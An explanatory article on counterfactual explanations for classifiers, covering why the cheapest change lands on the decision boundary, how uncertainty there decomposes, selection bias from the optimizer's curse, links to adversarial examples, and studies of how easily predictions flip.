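# Counterfactual explanations near decision boundaries: bias, uncertainty and trustworthiness

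## Counterfactual explanations, decision boundaries and uncertainty

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have had to differ for a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, to give a different answer. These explanations usually concern decisions about people. For example, if a lender's model rejects an application, the explanation names a larger income or bank balance with which the same model would have approved it. The original application is the factual instance, and the changed version is the counterfactual. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions because nobody has to disclose, or even understand, the inner workings of the model. People use them to learn how a model behaves or to find out what they could do about a decision. Advice about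 what to do is called recourse.

Most methods look for the smallest change to the input that switches the classifier's prediction, so the search ends on the decision boundary, the set of points where the predicted class changes. Critics object that predictions are least certain and most often wrong there, and conclude that such explanations are biased or of low quality. How far they are right depends on what happens at the boundary and on the meanings of "uncertain", "poorly defined" and "biased", which are each used in more than one sense in this debate.

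### A refused loan as an optimisation problem

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old loan applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her current account. The bank's model rejects her application, and the bank tells her that she would get the loan if she reapplied with a balance of $14,000. In certain circumstances, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives someone in her position a right to a clear and meaningful explanation.

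To see where a figure like $14,000 comes from, suppose that the model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and that the bank approves everyone at 0.5 or above. Write x for the applicant as she is, x′ for a changed version of her, f for the score and y′ for the score she wants. Wachter and colleagues choose the x′ that minimises

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The squared term is the prediction loss, which is zero when the changed applicant gets exactly the target score. The term d(x, x′) is the distance between the original applicant and the changed one, and λ sets how heavily the prediction loss counts relative to that distance. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem for one value of λ, raise λ, and solve it again until the score comes close enough to the target. Because the search can get stuck in a poor local solution, they start it from several random points and keep the best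 result.

An invented example shows the effect of raising λ. The applicant's present score is 0.3, each extra $1,000 in the account adds 0.02, and the distance counts each $5,000 as one unit. With a target of 0.5, the balance stays at $4,000 when λ is 25 or less. It rises to $9,000 at λ = 50, $13,000 at λ = 250 and $13,900 at λ = 2,500, approaching $14,000, the balance at which the score reaches 0.5. With a target of 0.6, it would approach $19,000 instead, so the choice of y′ partly determines how far past the boundary the advice goes.

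The choice of distance matters at least as much. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by its median absolute deviation (the median gap between people's values and the median value), which measures how much the feature usually varies, and then adding up the results. The unit for balances is still $5,000. Suppose the unit for incomes is $10,000, and that a raise of $25,000 with no extra savings would also bring the applicant to 0.5. The raise is a change of 2.5 units, the extra $10,000 of savings is a change of 2, and going halfway on each is a change of 2.25, so the closest counterfactual changes only her balance. This distance tends to produce short explanations that change few features. If the distance squared each change before adding, the closest counterfactual would instead add about $6,100 to her balance and $9,800 to her income, and it would be just as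 correct for the same applicant and model.

A poorly chosen distance measure can give absurd results. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict first-year law school grades from students' earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. With plain squared distance and no rescaling, the search tended to change the grade average, which has a much narrower range than the exam score, and some of its counterfactuals had grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. Rescaling brought the averages back to ordinary values.

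Many later papers write the problem in a constrained form, which drops λ. Among all inputs that the classifier puts in the wanted class, find the one with the lowest cost:

minimise c(x, x′) over all x′ with f(x′) ≥ 0.5

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) uses this version and includes all other considerations in the cost c. For example, a very high cost on any change that makes the applicant younger keeps such changes out of the solution. *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) calls solutions of the original problem closest counterfactuals, and the name also fits solutions of the constrained problem.

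Researchers judge counterfactuals by many properties, and three matter most here. Validity means that the classifier assigns the counterfactual to the desired class. Proximity means that the counterfactual is close to the factual instance under the chosen distance. Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier (2025) call this property similarity in *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Plausibility means that the counterfactual resembles inputs that occur in the data.

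The basic objective rewards validity and proximity but has no term for plausibility. Wachter and colleagues recognised this from the start and compared counterfactuals with adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an image that people hardly notice but that flip the classifier's answer. The altered images seem to lie just outside the space of real images. A counterfactual search is meant to find a close possible world, and they considered possibility at least as important as closeness. Kuhl and colleagues add a constraint that x′ must belong to a set of plausible points.

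### Why the cheapest change ends on the boundary

The solution lies on the boundary largely regardless of the particular model or distance. Fokkema and colleagues prove this by contradiction, assuming that the approved region includes its edge and that the cost function keeps increasing along the straight line from the factual instance to the counterfactual.

1. Suppose that the cheapest approved point lies strictly inside the approved region, with nothing but approved points immediately around it.
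2. Draw a line to it from the factual instance. The line starts outside the region and ends inside, so it crosses the edge somewhere before its end.
3. The crossing point is approved, since the region includes its edge. It is therefore a valid counterfactual.
4. The crossing point comes earlier on the line, and cost rises along the line, so it is cheaper than the supposed cheapest point. That is impossible.

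For the loan applicant, the line runs through balances of $5,000, $10,000 and so on. A balance of $20,000 would get her the loan, but so would $14,000, which she reaches first and at a lower cost. Fokkema and colleagues note that the path need not be straight as long as the cost rises along it, so the result also holds when the applicant cannot take the direct route.

The argument does not depend on the classifier's accuracy, the number of features or the amount of training data. It fails when the objective being minimised can decrease along the way. Some methods add a penalty for unusual inputs, which may shrink as the point moves in among approved applicants, so the solution can lie past the boundary. Fokkema and colleagues still expect many of those solutions to stay near the boundary, depending on how the method balances the penalty against distance. The result also changes slightly for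 features that move in whole steps, such as the number of dependants, because the solution is then the permitted value on the approved side with the lowest objective.

A point on the decision boundary has refused points right beside it, and the applicant cannot know in which directions they lie. In Günther and colleagues' example, she plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. She assumes that a higher income and a balance above $14,000 cannot hurt her application, and that the advice still holds for someone two years older. If the boundary is smooth and slopes the way common sense suggests, she is right. If the bank uses a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees and can have a jagged boundary, any of these assumptions may be false, even though $14,000 was a correct counterfactual when she received it.

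### What a score of one half can mean

At $14,000 the applicant's score is 0.5, which may not mean that the model lacks the knowledge to predict the outcome. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates this with a coin. Someone who knows that the coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin and averages over every possible bias, treating each as equally likely. The probability alone therefore doesn't show how much is known about the coin.

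The fair coin is a case of aleatoric uncertainty. The outcome is random, so further tosses will not make the next one easier to predict. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance, which information can reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of asking whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person may be as unsure about that as about the coin, but can find the answer in a dictionary. In classification, aleatoric uncertainty arises where the classes overlap, so that people with the same recorded features have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty arises where several models are plausible given the data but make different predictions.

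A common way to tell the two apart in practice is to train an ensemble, a set of models for the same task, and compare their predictions. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), for example, uses ten copies of a model that differ in their random starting weights and in the random batches of data they train on. The measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. For two classes, with a probability p for one of them, it is

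H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

in bits. It is 0 when p is 0 or 1, and it reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. For an ensemble with members p₁ to p_M, the standard decomposition is:

- Total uncertainty: the entropy of the average prediction, H((p₁ + … + p_M) / M).
- Aleatoric uncertainty: the average entropy of the members, (H(p₁) + … + H(p_M)) / M.
- Epistemic uncertainty: the total minus the aleatoric part.

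*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) explains the reasoning behind the formulas. The average entropy of the members is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if one knew which model was right, so it is natural to count it as aleatoric. The difference between the total entropy and this average is the mutual information. It measures how much, on average, learning the outcome would help to tell the models apart, and it is zero when they all agree.

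Two ensembles of two members each can have the same average prediction of 0.5 for the applicant at $14,000 but different kinds of uncertainty. In the first, both members output 0.5. The entropy of the average is 1 bit and so is the entropy of each member's prediction, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. In the second, one member outputs 0.95 and the other 0.05. The total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but each member's prediction is nearly certain, with an entropy of about 0.29 bits. The remaining 0.71 bits are epistemic.

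| Members' predictions | Average | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Total uncertainty is the same in every row because a point on the boundary of the averaged model has an average prediction of 0.5, which gives 1 bit of total uncertainty. Total uncertainty at a boundary counterfactual therefore shows only that the point is on the boundary. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, make the more general point that total entropy alone cannot separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

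The last row shows a known weakness of the decomposition. One member would approve the applicant and the other would refuse her, yet the formula attributes only 0.03 bits to the disagreement. Gillis and Trappenberg report the criticism that the epistemic term stays low when members make vague but differing predictions. We should expect vague predictions near a decision boundary.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on choices made before training, such as which features to record. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap with one feature but separate cleanly when a second is added. If the bank started recording whether applicants have permanent jobs, some of the apparent randomness in repayment might disappear. But the model would be harder to fit and would need more data, so epistemic uncertainty would tend to rise. Gillis and Trappenberg therefore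 call the split a modelling convention, not a property of the data.

### Overlap, thin data and disagreement

Critics who say that the region around a decision boundary is poorly defined may be describing any of three situations. These can occur together but have different remedies.

The classes may overlap. For example, the bank may have thousands of past loans to people very like the applicant at $14,000, half of whom repaid. Its boundary could then be in the right place, and every member of a good ensemble would output about 0.5. More records of the same kind would confirm that figure but wouldn't improve anyone's chances. The applicant can leave the overlap only by moving further into the approved region. To shrink the overlap, the bank would have to record new kinds of information about its customers.

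Perhaps hardly anyone with her age and income ever held a balance near $14,000, and the model placed its boundary there with little data. Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, measure local data support as the distance from a point to its twentieth-nearest known example of the wanted class. They warn that a small change can flip a prediction and still end where support is weak. An ensemble will not necessarily reveal this problem. Sokol and colleagues explain that a linear model treats a point as more certain the further it lies from the boundary, even if there are no data nearby. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of an isolated point that every straight line consistent with the data puts in one class, but that some curves consistent with the data put in the other. A low estimate of epistemic uncertainty therefore means that the ensemble's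 members agree, and they may agree only because they are all restricted to the same kind of boundary.

Finally, equally good models may disagree about where the boundary lies. One may approve the applicant at $12,000 and another at $17,000, with the same accuracy on past loans. Limited data often cause this, but the choice of model and the details of training can too. Gemou and colleagues kept the numerical representation of the inputs fixed and retrained only the final linear classifier, with different starting values and settings. Accuracy hardly changed, but nearby counterfactuals became substantially easier or harder to find. The applicant's $14,000 therefore depends partly on which of several defensible models the bank deployed.

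The claim that closest counterfactuals are biased uses the word in its statistical sense, meaning that the suggested points are off in a consistent direction, so the error does not cancel out over many applicants. The suspected cause is the search itself, since the nearest crossing of an estimated boundary tends to be where estimation error has moved the boundary towards the applicant. If a perfect model would have put the boundary at $16,000, her target is $2,000 too low. This bias is different from unfairness to a group, which counterfactuals can help to expose. When Wachter and colleagues restricted race to its two recorded values in the law school data, the counterfactuals for Black students always changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race. A bank could remove any such dependence from its model and still give every applicant a target that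 is too low.

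## The case against counterfactuals at the boundary

An applicant can follow a counterfactual, get the loan and end up worse off. In *FACE*, Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019) describe a man who makes the suggested changes and is approved when he reapplies. They argue that he runs a high risk of defaulting if the changes have moved him to a region where the model is highly uncertain. They also say that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially close to a decision boundary. If they are right, searching for the smallest change moves applicants to where approval is the weakest evidence that they can repay.

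Poyiadzi and colleagues illustrate this with a drawing of four points that a classifier puts in the wanted class. Point A is the closest counterfactual, with little data around it. B lies far past the boundary but also in a nearly empty region. C and D lie well past the boundary among many known examples. The team prefers D because a path through dense data connects it to the starting point, and their algorithm searches for such paths.

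Point A has a small margin (its score barely passes the threshold) and little data around it. Poyiadzi and colleagues name both as sources of uncertainty, but because both are present at A, the drawing cannot show which one causes the harm. Their experiments do not settle this either. The researchers ran the algorithm on an artificial data set and on images of handwritten digits to see which counterfactuals it found, but did not measure whether predictions were worse near the boundary.

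If data are plentiful, the case against counterfactuals at the boundary has to rest on their small margin or on selection bias, the tendency of a search to pick places where the estimated boundary is too close to the input. Only the margin argument would still apply if the model were perfect.

### Even odds under a perfect model

Suppose the bank's model is perfectly calibrated, so that exactly 70% of applicants with a score of 0.7 repay, and likewise for every other score. The applicant saves until her balance reaches $14,000, which raises her score to 0.5, and the bank approves her. Her chance of defaulting is one half, as high as any approved applicant's. Fokkema and colleagues point out that uncertainty about the true class peaks at the boundary, so the classifier is more likely to be wrong about people who move there. Their proof that recourse can raise a classifier's error starts from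 this observation.

Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, describe a neural network that mistook a handwritten 5 for a 3. They looked for counterfactual images that the network would classify as a 5, and tested one from a method meant to produce plausible counterfactuals. Over 100 runs with parts of the network switched off at random, the average probability that the network assigned to this image being a 5 was 0.56, compared with 0.99 for the nearest real image of a 5.

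The odds at the boundary depend on the threshold. A lender that loses more on a default than it earns on a good loan might approve only applicants whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 0.9. Applicants at that boundary are still the riskiest the lender accepts, but nine in ten of them repay. The coin-flip version of the argument therefore holds only if the threshold is near one half and the scores match real frequencies. Delaney and colleagues warn that the raw scores of neural networks are often overconfident. When they showed pictures of clothing to a network trained on digits, it often classified a shirt as an eight with about 99% confidence. Aiming for a higher score therefore doesn't guarantee a safer counterfactual.

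A small margin also leaves no room for imprecision. *Probabilistically Robust Recourse* (2022) gives a formula for people who carry out advice with random, normally distributed errors. For a linear score, such as the one inside a logistic regression model, the margin needed to keep the failure rate at r is

s = σ · ‖∇f‖ · Φ⁻¹(1 − r)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the errors, ‖∇f‖ is the slope of the score and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With no margin, r is one half. If the applicant's final balance typically misses her target by $1,000 either way, she would have to aim for about $15,600 to reduce her risk of refusal to 5%. A change of model can also lead to a refusal. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) contains a theorem that advice that requires a smaller change is more likely to fail after an update.

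### Why the nearest crossing tends to be too near

A real bank has to estimate its boundary from data. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who always choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is right on average. This is because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high. A counterfactual search chooses the shortest estimated distance to the boundary, so it favours directions in which that estimate is too low.

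Suppose an applicant could change her application in five ways, and a perfect model's boundary lies at distance 1 in each, measured on a common scale. The bank's model estimates each distance with an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. The search then reports the smallest of the five estimates.

The smallest of five independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages −1.16, so the nearest estimated crossing lies on average at 1 − 0.2 × 1.16, or about 0.77. The reported point is truly across the boundary only if its distance is at least 1. Because it is the nearest of the five, this requires that none of the five errors is negative, which has probability (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32.

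The averages for other numbers of directions follow from Smith and Winkler's results, which Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces:

| Independent directions | Average distance of the nearest estimated crossing | Chance that it is truly across |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1 in 2 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1 in 4 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 1 in 32 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1 in 1,024 |

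With only one direction, there is no average bias, but the point still falls short half the time. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, makes a similar calculation for auctions. If one of ten bidders knows exactly what an item is worth, that bidder wins only when the other nine all guess too low, about once in 500 auctions.

Every point in the table is a valid counterfactual because the bank's model approves it. An applicant who falls short of the true boundary still gets her loan, but her real chance of repaying is below the level the bank meant to require.

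The direction of the bias doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. Ben-Haim gives a short proof for values, which carries over to distances. Let c be the direction that the search chooses, and let t be the direction in which the true boundary is nearest. Then

true(c) − estimated(c) ≥ true(t) − estimated(c) ≥ true(t) − estimated(t)

The left inequality holds because no direction has a smaller true distance than t, and the right one because no direction has a smaller estimated distance than c. The last difference is zero on average if the estimates are unbiased, so the average shortfall in the chosen direction cannot be negative. The proof holds for any number of directions, even if the errors are correlated.

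### How much the bias shrinks

Two assumptions in the illustration make the bias large. The first is that the errors in the five crossings are independent. But all five crossings come from one model, and a model whose scores are too favourable overall brings all of them closer. This shared error does not change which crossing is nearest, just as a bias common to all judges does not change the winner in Arbuzov's account.

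Suppose every pair of errors has the same correlation and each error still has a standard deviation of 0.2. At a correlation of 0.5, the nearest crossing lies at 0.84 on average and is truly across the boundary 1 time in 6. At a correlation of 0.9, it lies at 0.93 on average and is truly across a little over a third of the time. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the result is the same as with one direction.

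The other assumption is that all five true distances are equal, which makes it easy for errors to decide the choice. If one direction is much shorter than the others, the search will usually pick it despite the errors. Unequal distances therefore reduce the bias, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported, because their simulation contained a mistake. In their corrected figures (Smith and Winkler, 2007), the bias with three options is 0.85 standard deviations when the true values are equal, 0.54 when they are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. For boundaries at 1, 1.2 and 1.4, with the same errors as before, the average shortfall is therefore about 0.11, compared with 0.17 for three equal distances.

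The number of independent directions in a real search probably depends on the model. A straight boundary can be wrong in only a few ways, so its errors in different directions are closely linked. A random forest or a large neural network can be wrong in one direction and right in the next. Limiting the advice to two or three features would reduce the bias, which can be largest when the search covers thousands of pixels.

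The harm also depends on how quickly the true odds change near the boundary. Suppose a perfect model would require $16,000, as in the earlier example, and the true chance of repayment rises by 2 percentage points per $1,000. The applicant's true chance of repaying at $14,000 is then 46%. Most of her risk comes from the small margin, and selection bias adds only 4 points. If the classes hardly overlap, selection bias causes most of the risk, because the true odds change abruptly at the true boundary. A point slightly past that boundary is safe, but one that falls slightly short is nearly always in the wrong class.

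### What researchers have measured

No published work seems to measure this bias for closest counterfactuals. The nearest measurement concerns the choice of policies. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated a scheme for assigning refugees to cities in which no assignment could raise expected employment above that of random assignment. They fitted a model to the simulated data and used it both to find the best assignment and to estimate its benefit. The estimated gain was around 60%, although the true gain was zero. Published estimates for such schemes range from 22% to 75%.

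This shows that optimising over a fitted model can produce large false gains, but the size of the effect doesn't transfer to loan advice, because a refugee scheme makes many choices at once and its objective is different from a distance to a boundary. In a more relevant theoretical result from the same paper, Bastani and colleagues show that false gains can remain even when one model chooses the policy and a second, trained on separate data, evaluates it. Separate data remove the link between the two models' random errors, but both models can still have the same systematic error.

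That is a problem for a natural way of checking counterfactuals. *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* (2021) proposes an "oracle score", the share of counterfactuals that both the original classifier and a separately trained one assign to the target class. Agreement between the two is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes. The paper also warns that the score may reflect the second classifier more than the first.

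In *Improving Counterfactual Truthfulness for Molecular Property Prediction through Uncertainty Quantification*, Teufel, Leinweber and Friederich (2025) trained models to predict a molecular property that software can calculate exactly for any valid structure, so they could check counterfactuals against the right answer. For each molecule, they generated every valid structure one edit away and kept the ten with the largest predicted change. They counted a counterfactual as truthful if the values of the original and edited molecules differed by more than the model's errors on the two could account for. By this standard, 94% to 95% of the counterfactuals from ensembles were truthful before any filtering, compared with 77% from a somewhat less accurate single model.

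Those results are good for a search that deliberately picks extreme predictions. But the models were almost perfect on ordinary test molecules, and the search looked for the largest predicted change instead of the nearest point across the decision boundary. A moderate error rarely cancels a large predicted change, but even a small error can put a point near the boundary on the wrong side.

### Closest counterfactuals and adversarial examples

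In images of digits, the classes hardly overlap. If a search starts from a 3 and stops short of the true boundary, the result is still a picture of a 3, but the network classifies it as another digit, such as a 9. Such an input is an adversarial example, which Wachter and colleagues described as "a counterfactual by a different name". *Semantics and explanation* (2020) later defined adversarial examples and counterfactuals as solutions of the same optimisation problem and concluded that they are formally equivalent.

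The methods for generating counterfactuals and adversarial examples also overlap. The simplest kind of recourse divides the applicant's shortfall in score by the slope of the score and moves her that far in the steepest direction. If she is 0.2 short and each additional $1,000 in savings raises her score by 0.02, she is advised to save another $10,000. *The Signed Geometry of One-Shot Recourse* (2026) notes that this step is the same as one iteration of DeepFool, a method for generating adversarial examples. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent and derive limits on how far apart their solutions can be.

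One reply is that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples have different aims. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review, distinguishes the terms partly because attackers often want to go far past the boundary and cause a confident mistake. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) objects that the aim depends on the user. An applicant might want a counterfactual to trick the bank, for example by claiming two more pets than she has, and an attacker might want realistic inputs because they are harder to spot.

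Freiesleben distinguishes adversarial examples from counterfactuals mainly by whether the model must get the input wrong, which is required for an adversarial example but not for a counterfactual. He gives the hypothetical case of an image classifier that never makes a mistake. A search could still start from a 3 and find the most similar picture of a 9, so counterfactuals would exist, but nobody could construct an adversarial example. A lesser difference is that an adversarial example only has to be close to the original, whereas a counterfactual has to be the closest input with a different label.

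This shows that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are different by definition, since one can exist without the other, but it is less useful for judging a particular counterfactual. A perfect classifier has no selection bias either, and with an imperfect one the closest counterfactual may well be an input that the model misclassifies. Checking that the counterfactual is valid cannot rule this out, because adversarial examples are valid too.

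A correct label is not enough to make a good explanation either. Delaney and colleagues applied a method modelled on that of Wachter and colleagues to digits their network had misclassified, and the resulting images often looked the same as the originals. If an invisible change leads the network to label a misclassified 5 correctly, the image is not adversarial in Freiesleben's sense, but a person looking at it learns nothing about why the network was wrong.

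Freiesleben argues that the problem is worst in images because of missing data. The training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, and the classes lie far apart. The model therefore very likely had no comparable training examples for an input that is close to the original but has a different label. Tables of loan applications have fewer features with simpler relations between them, and their counterfactuals usually change only a few features. Many methods for such data also keep the search near known examples. If he is right, a counterfactual in a region with many training examples is much less likely to be adversarial than one in a sparse region, even when both are equally close to the boundary.

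## The case that thin data is the problem, not closeness

A decision boundary can be almost exactly right where a bank has many past loans and badly wrong where it has few. Suppose the bank estimates the chance of repayment at a balance of $14,000 from the share of similar borrowers who repaid. The standard error of that share is half a percentage point with 10,000 such borrowers and 10 points with 25. If the true chance rises by 2 points per $1,000, as in the earlier example, errors of that size move the boundary by about $250 in the first case and $5,000 in the second. The closest counterfactual lies on the boundary in both cases, so an applicant cannot tell from its distance to the boundary how accurate the advice is.

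On this view, one should check how many known cases lie near the counterfactual. When there are too few samples to constrain a classifier, its decisions on new points "can be largely arbitrary", especially in spaces with many dimensions, according to *Geometrical Complexity of Classification Problems*. Overlap between the classes need not have the same effect. In *Data as a Lever*, Ganesh, Hsu and Farnadi (2025) compared data sets that differ in one example. They proved, under certain assumptions, that the data set with more overlap does not leave more models within a fixed limit on training loss, though comparisons between different tasks tend to show the opposite.

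Closeness to a decision boundary and thin data are easy to confuse because they often occur together. Some learning methods assume that class boundaries pass through regions with few data, which *Minimum Density Hyperplanes* (2015) calls the low-density separation assumption. Where it holds, the closest counterfactual is also in a region with few data. But *Structure of Classifier Boundaries* (2022) describes a classifier of DNA sequences whose boundary is denser near the training data. Far from those data, the classifier put nearly everything in one class, so a sequence could be far from any boundary and still have no evidence for its label.

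Either thin data or closeness to the boundary can be the larger problem. *Local nearest neighbour classification with applications to semi-supervised learning* (2017) analyses classifiers that label a point by its closest known examples. Under some conditions, most of their avoidable error comes from the region around the ideal boundary. When those conditions fail, most of it may come from the sparse outer parts of the data.

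### Counterfactuals cut off from the training data

In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to identify counterfactuals that no real case supports. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path that crosses no decision boundary connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class. An unjustified counterfactual lies in a pocket of the target class that contains no such example. On a toy data set, a random forest of three trees had such a pocket even though it classified 98% of test cases correctly.

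To look for pockets, the team draws a ball around the factual instance, just large enough to reach the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. They fill it with random points, keep those that the classifier assigns to that class, and link points that are very close together. A point is justified if a chain of links connects it to a training example. For the others, the team extends the search outwards until a chain reaches a training example or the group of points stops growing.

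Between 29% and 81% of test cases had at least one unjustified point nearby, depending on the data set and classifier, but the pockets of such points were often small. On a data set of iris flowers, 41% of cases had a pocket nearby, but on average only 0.05% of the sampled points in the target class were unjustified. The average was 27% on data about criminal reoffending, where pockets were most common. Laugel and colleagues then ran three counterfactual methods on the cases where more than a quarter of the points were unjustified. Even in these cases, between 63% and 100% of the counterfactuals were justified.

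The test cannot detect problems in some kinds of model. Logistic regression has no unjustified counterfactuals by design, since all points on one side of its straight boundary are connected, but it can still approve an applicant unlike anyone in the data. *Unjustified Classification Regions and Counterfactual Explanations In Machine Learning* confirms that the choice of learning algorithm heavily affects the risk of unjustified counterfactuals.

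Deep image classifiers seem to pass just as easily. In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) searched for paths between pairs of images that a network gave the same label. They found one for every pair, even when one image was random noise altered until the network gave it that label. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) tested six newer networks. They drew 6,000 closed loops through images of the same predicted class and filled each one with more images of that class, so the regions appear to have no holes at the resolution tested. If nearly everything in a class is connected, a path to a real example does not protect against adversarial examples.

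Distance to the nearest known cases is a more demanding test. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) takes the distance from a counterfactual to the nearest correctly classified example of its class, and divides it by that example's distance to its own nearest neighbour in the class. For one flower, the closest counterfactual scored 0.82, so it was about as near to a real example as real examples are to each other. For the same flower, a method that searches for the most confident prediction within a set distance moved away from the boundary into emptier space, and its counterfactual scored 12.98.

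### Measuring both distances

Gemou and colleagues compare distance to the boundary with distance to known cases in a single study. They use pretrained encoders, networks that turn an image or a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. A linear classifier, known as the head, gives each class a score based on the embedding z, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. With h₁ for the score of the predicted class and h₂ for that of the runner-up, their estimate of the distance to the boundary is

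b(z) = |h₁(z) − h₂(z)| / ‖∇(h₁ − h₂)(z)‖

The numerator is the predicted class's lead, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which that lead changes as the embedding moves. If the lead is 2 and can shrink by 4 per unit of movement, the boundary is half a unit away. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) For a linear head, the ratio is the exact distance to the boundary between those two classes, because the rate is the same everywhere. For a curved boundary, it is an approximation. With more than two classes, the boundary with a third class may be closer.

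Here they measure local data support by the distance to the twentieth-nearest example of the runner-up class. The results changed little when they used the fifth, tenth or fiftieth neighbour instead.

To see how easily predictions change, Gemou and colleagues run the same search on every model:

1. Start at the embedding of a real input and take the runner-up as the target class.
2. Move in the direction that raises the target's score fastest.
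3. If a step leaves a ball of fixed radius around the start, return to the nearest point of the ball.
4. Stop when the prediction changes or the steps run out.

The flip rate is the share of inputs for which the search changes the prediction. The search aims only to raise the target class's score, not to lower the predicted class's score, so it may not take the shortest route. If the two classes' weight vectors are equally long and at right angles, it travels about 1.4 times the shortest distance. The researchers describe the search as a standard test of models, not as a way to find the best counterfactual.

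### Equal accuracy, different flip rates

The experiments cover five data sets: drawings of simple shapes, handwritten digits (MNIST), chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, film reviews (IMDb), and film posters with plot summaries (MM-IMDb). For each data set, Gemou and colleagues compared the two encoders whose accuracies were closest. The table gives all differences in percentage points. Its last column comes from the experiment mentioned earlier, in which they retrained only the head. That column covers every encoder they tried on the data set.

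| Data set | Encoders compared | Accuracy gap | Flip-rate gap | Range of flip rates across retrained heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 | 53 | 11 to 13 |
| MNIST | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 | 65 | 12 to 26 |
| Chest X-rays | ResNet-50, ViT | 1 | 27 | 6 to 36 |
| IMDb | BERT, RoBERTa | 0 | 19 | 10 to 33 |
| MM-IMDb | CLIP, SigLIP2 | 2 | 15 | 12 to 59 |

Two MNIST models with nearly the same accuracy differ by 65 points in how often the search can change their predictions. Part of that gap may come from the scale of their embeddings. Doubling one encoder's embeddings and halving its head's weights would leave every prediction the same but put each boundary twice as far away, so a ball of the same radius would cover half as much of the distance. Gemou and colleagues used one radius for all models on a data set. They checked whether scale affects their results by rescaling the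 measure of support, but they did not rescale the radius.

The experiment with retrained heads avoids this problem because the embeddings stay the same. For one combination of encoders on MM-IMDb, the flip rate varied by 59 points between heads while accuracy varied by 2. For BERT on film reviews, the flip rate varied by 33 points with no measurable change in accuracy. The 36-point variation on chest X-rays is weaker evidence because accuracy also varied by 14 points.

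These results fit the idea that a boundary is arbitrary where data are thin. If few examples lie between two classes, a head's boundary can shift across the gap with almost no change in how the examples are classified. But the study does not show that thin data caused the heads to disagree, because it does not check whether they disagreed most where data were thinnest.

Some of the variation may also be avoidable. With a penalty on large weights, the usual training problem for a linear head has a single best solution, so heads that differ only in their starting values probably differ because training stopped before reaching it. The researchers stopped training early, based on validation accuracy. They also compared their heads with support vector machines, which choose the linear boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Heads closer to the support vector machine solution tended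 to have higher flip rates.

In another experiment, the team varied the strength of the penalty on large weights. This changed the average distance to the boundary but had little effect on accuracy. Flip rates fell as the distance grew.

### What support adds

Gemou and colleagues next tried to predict the search's outcome on held-out inputs. Accuracy and loss explained little of the variation. Distance to the boundary explained much more, and using support as well improved the predictions further.

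Boundary distance predicts success almost by construction, since a search confined to a ball can only succeed if the boundary passes through it. Support is a more informative predictor, but the researchers measure it at the original input, where the search starts. They found that predictions flip more readily when that input is already near examples of the target class. A bank could use this to estimate which applicants have a nearby counterfactual, but not to judge whether a particular counterfactual is good advice.

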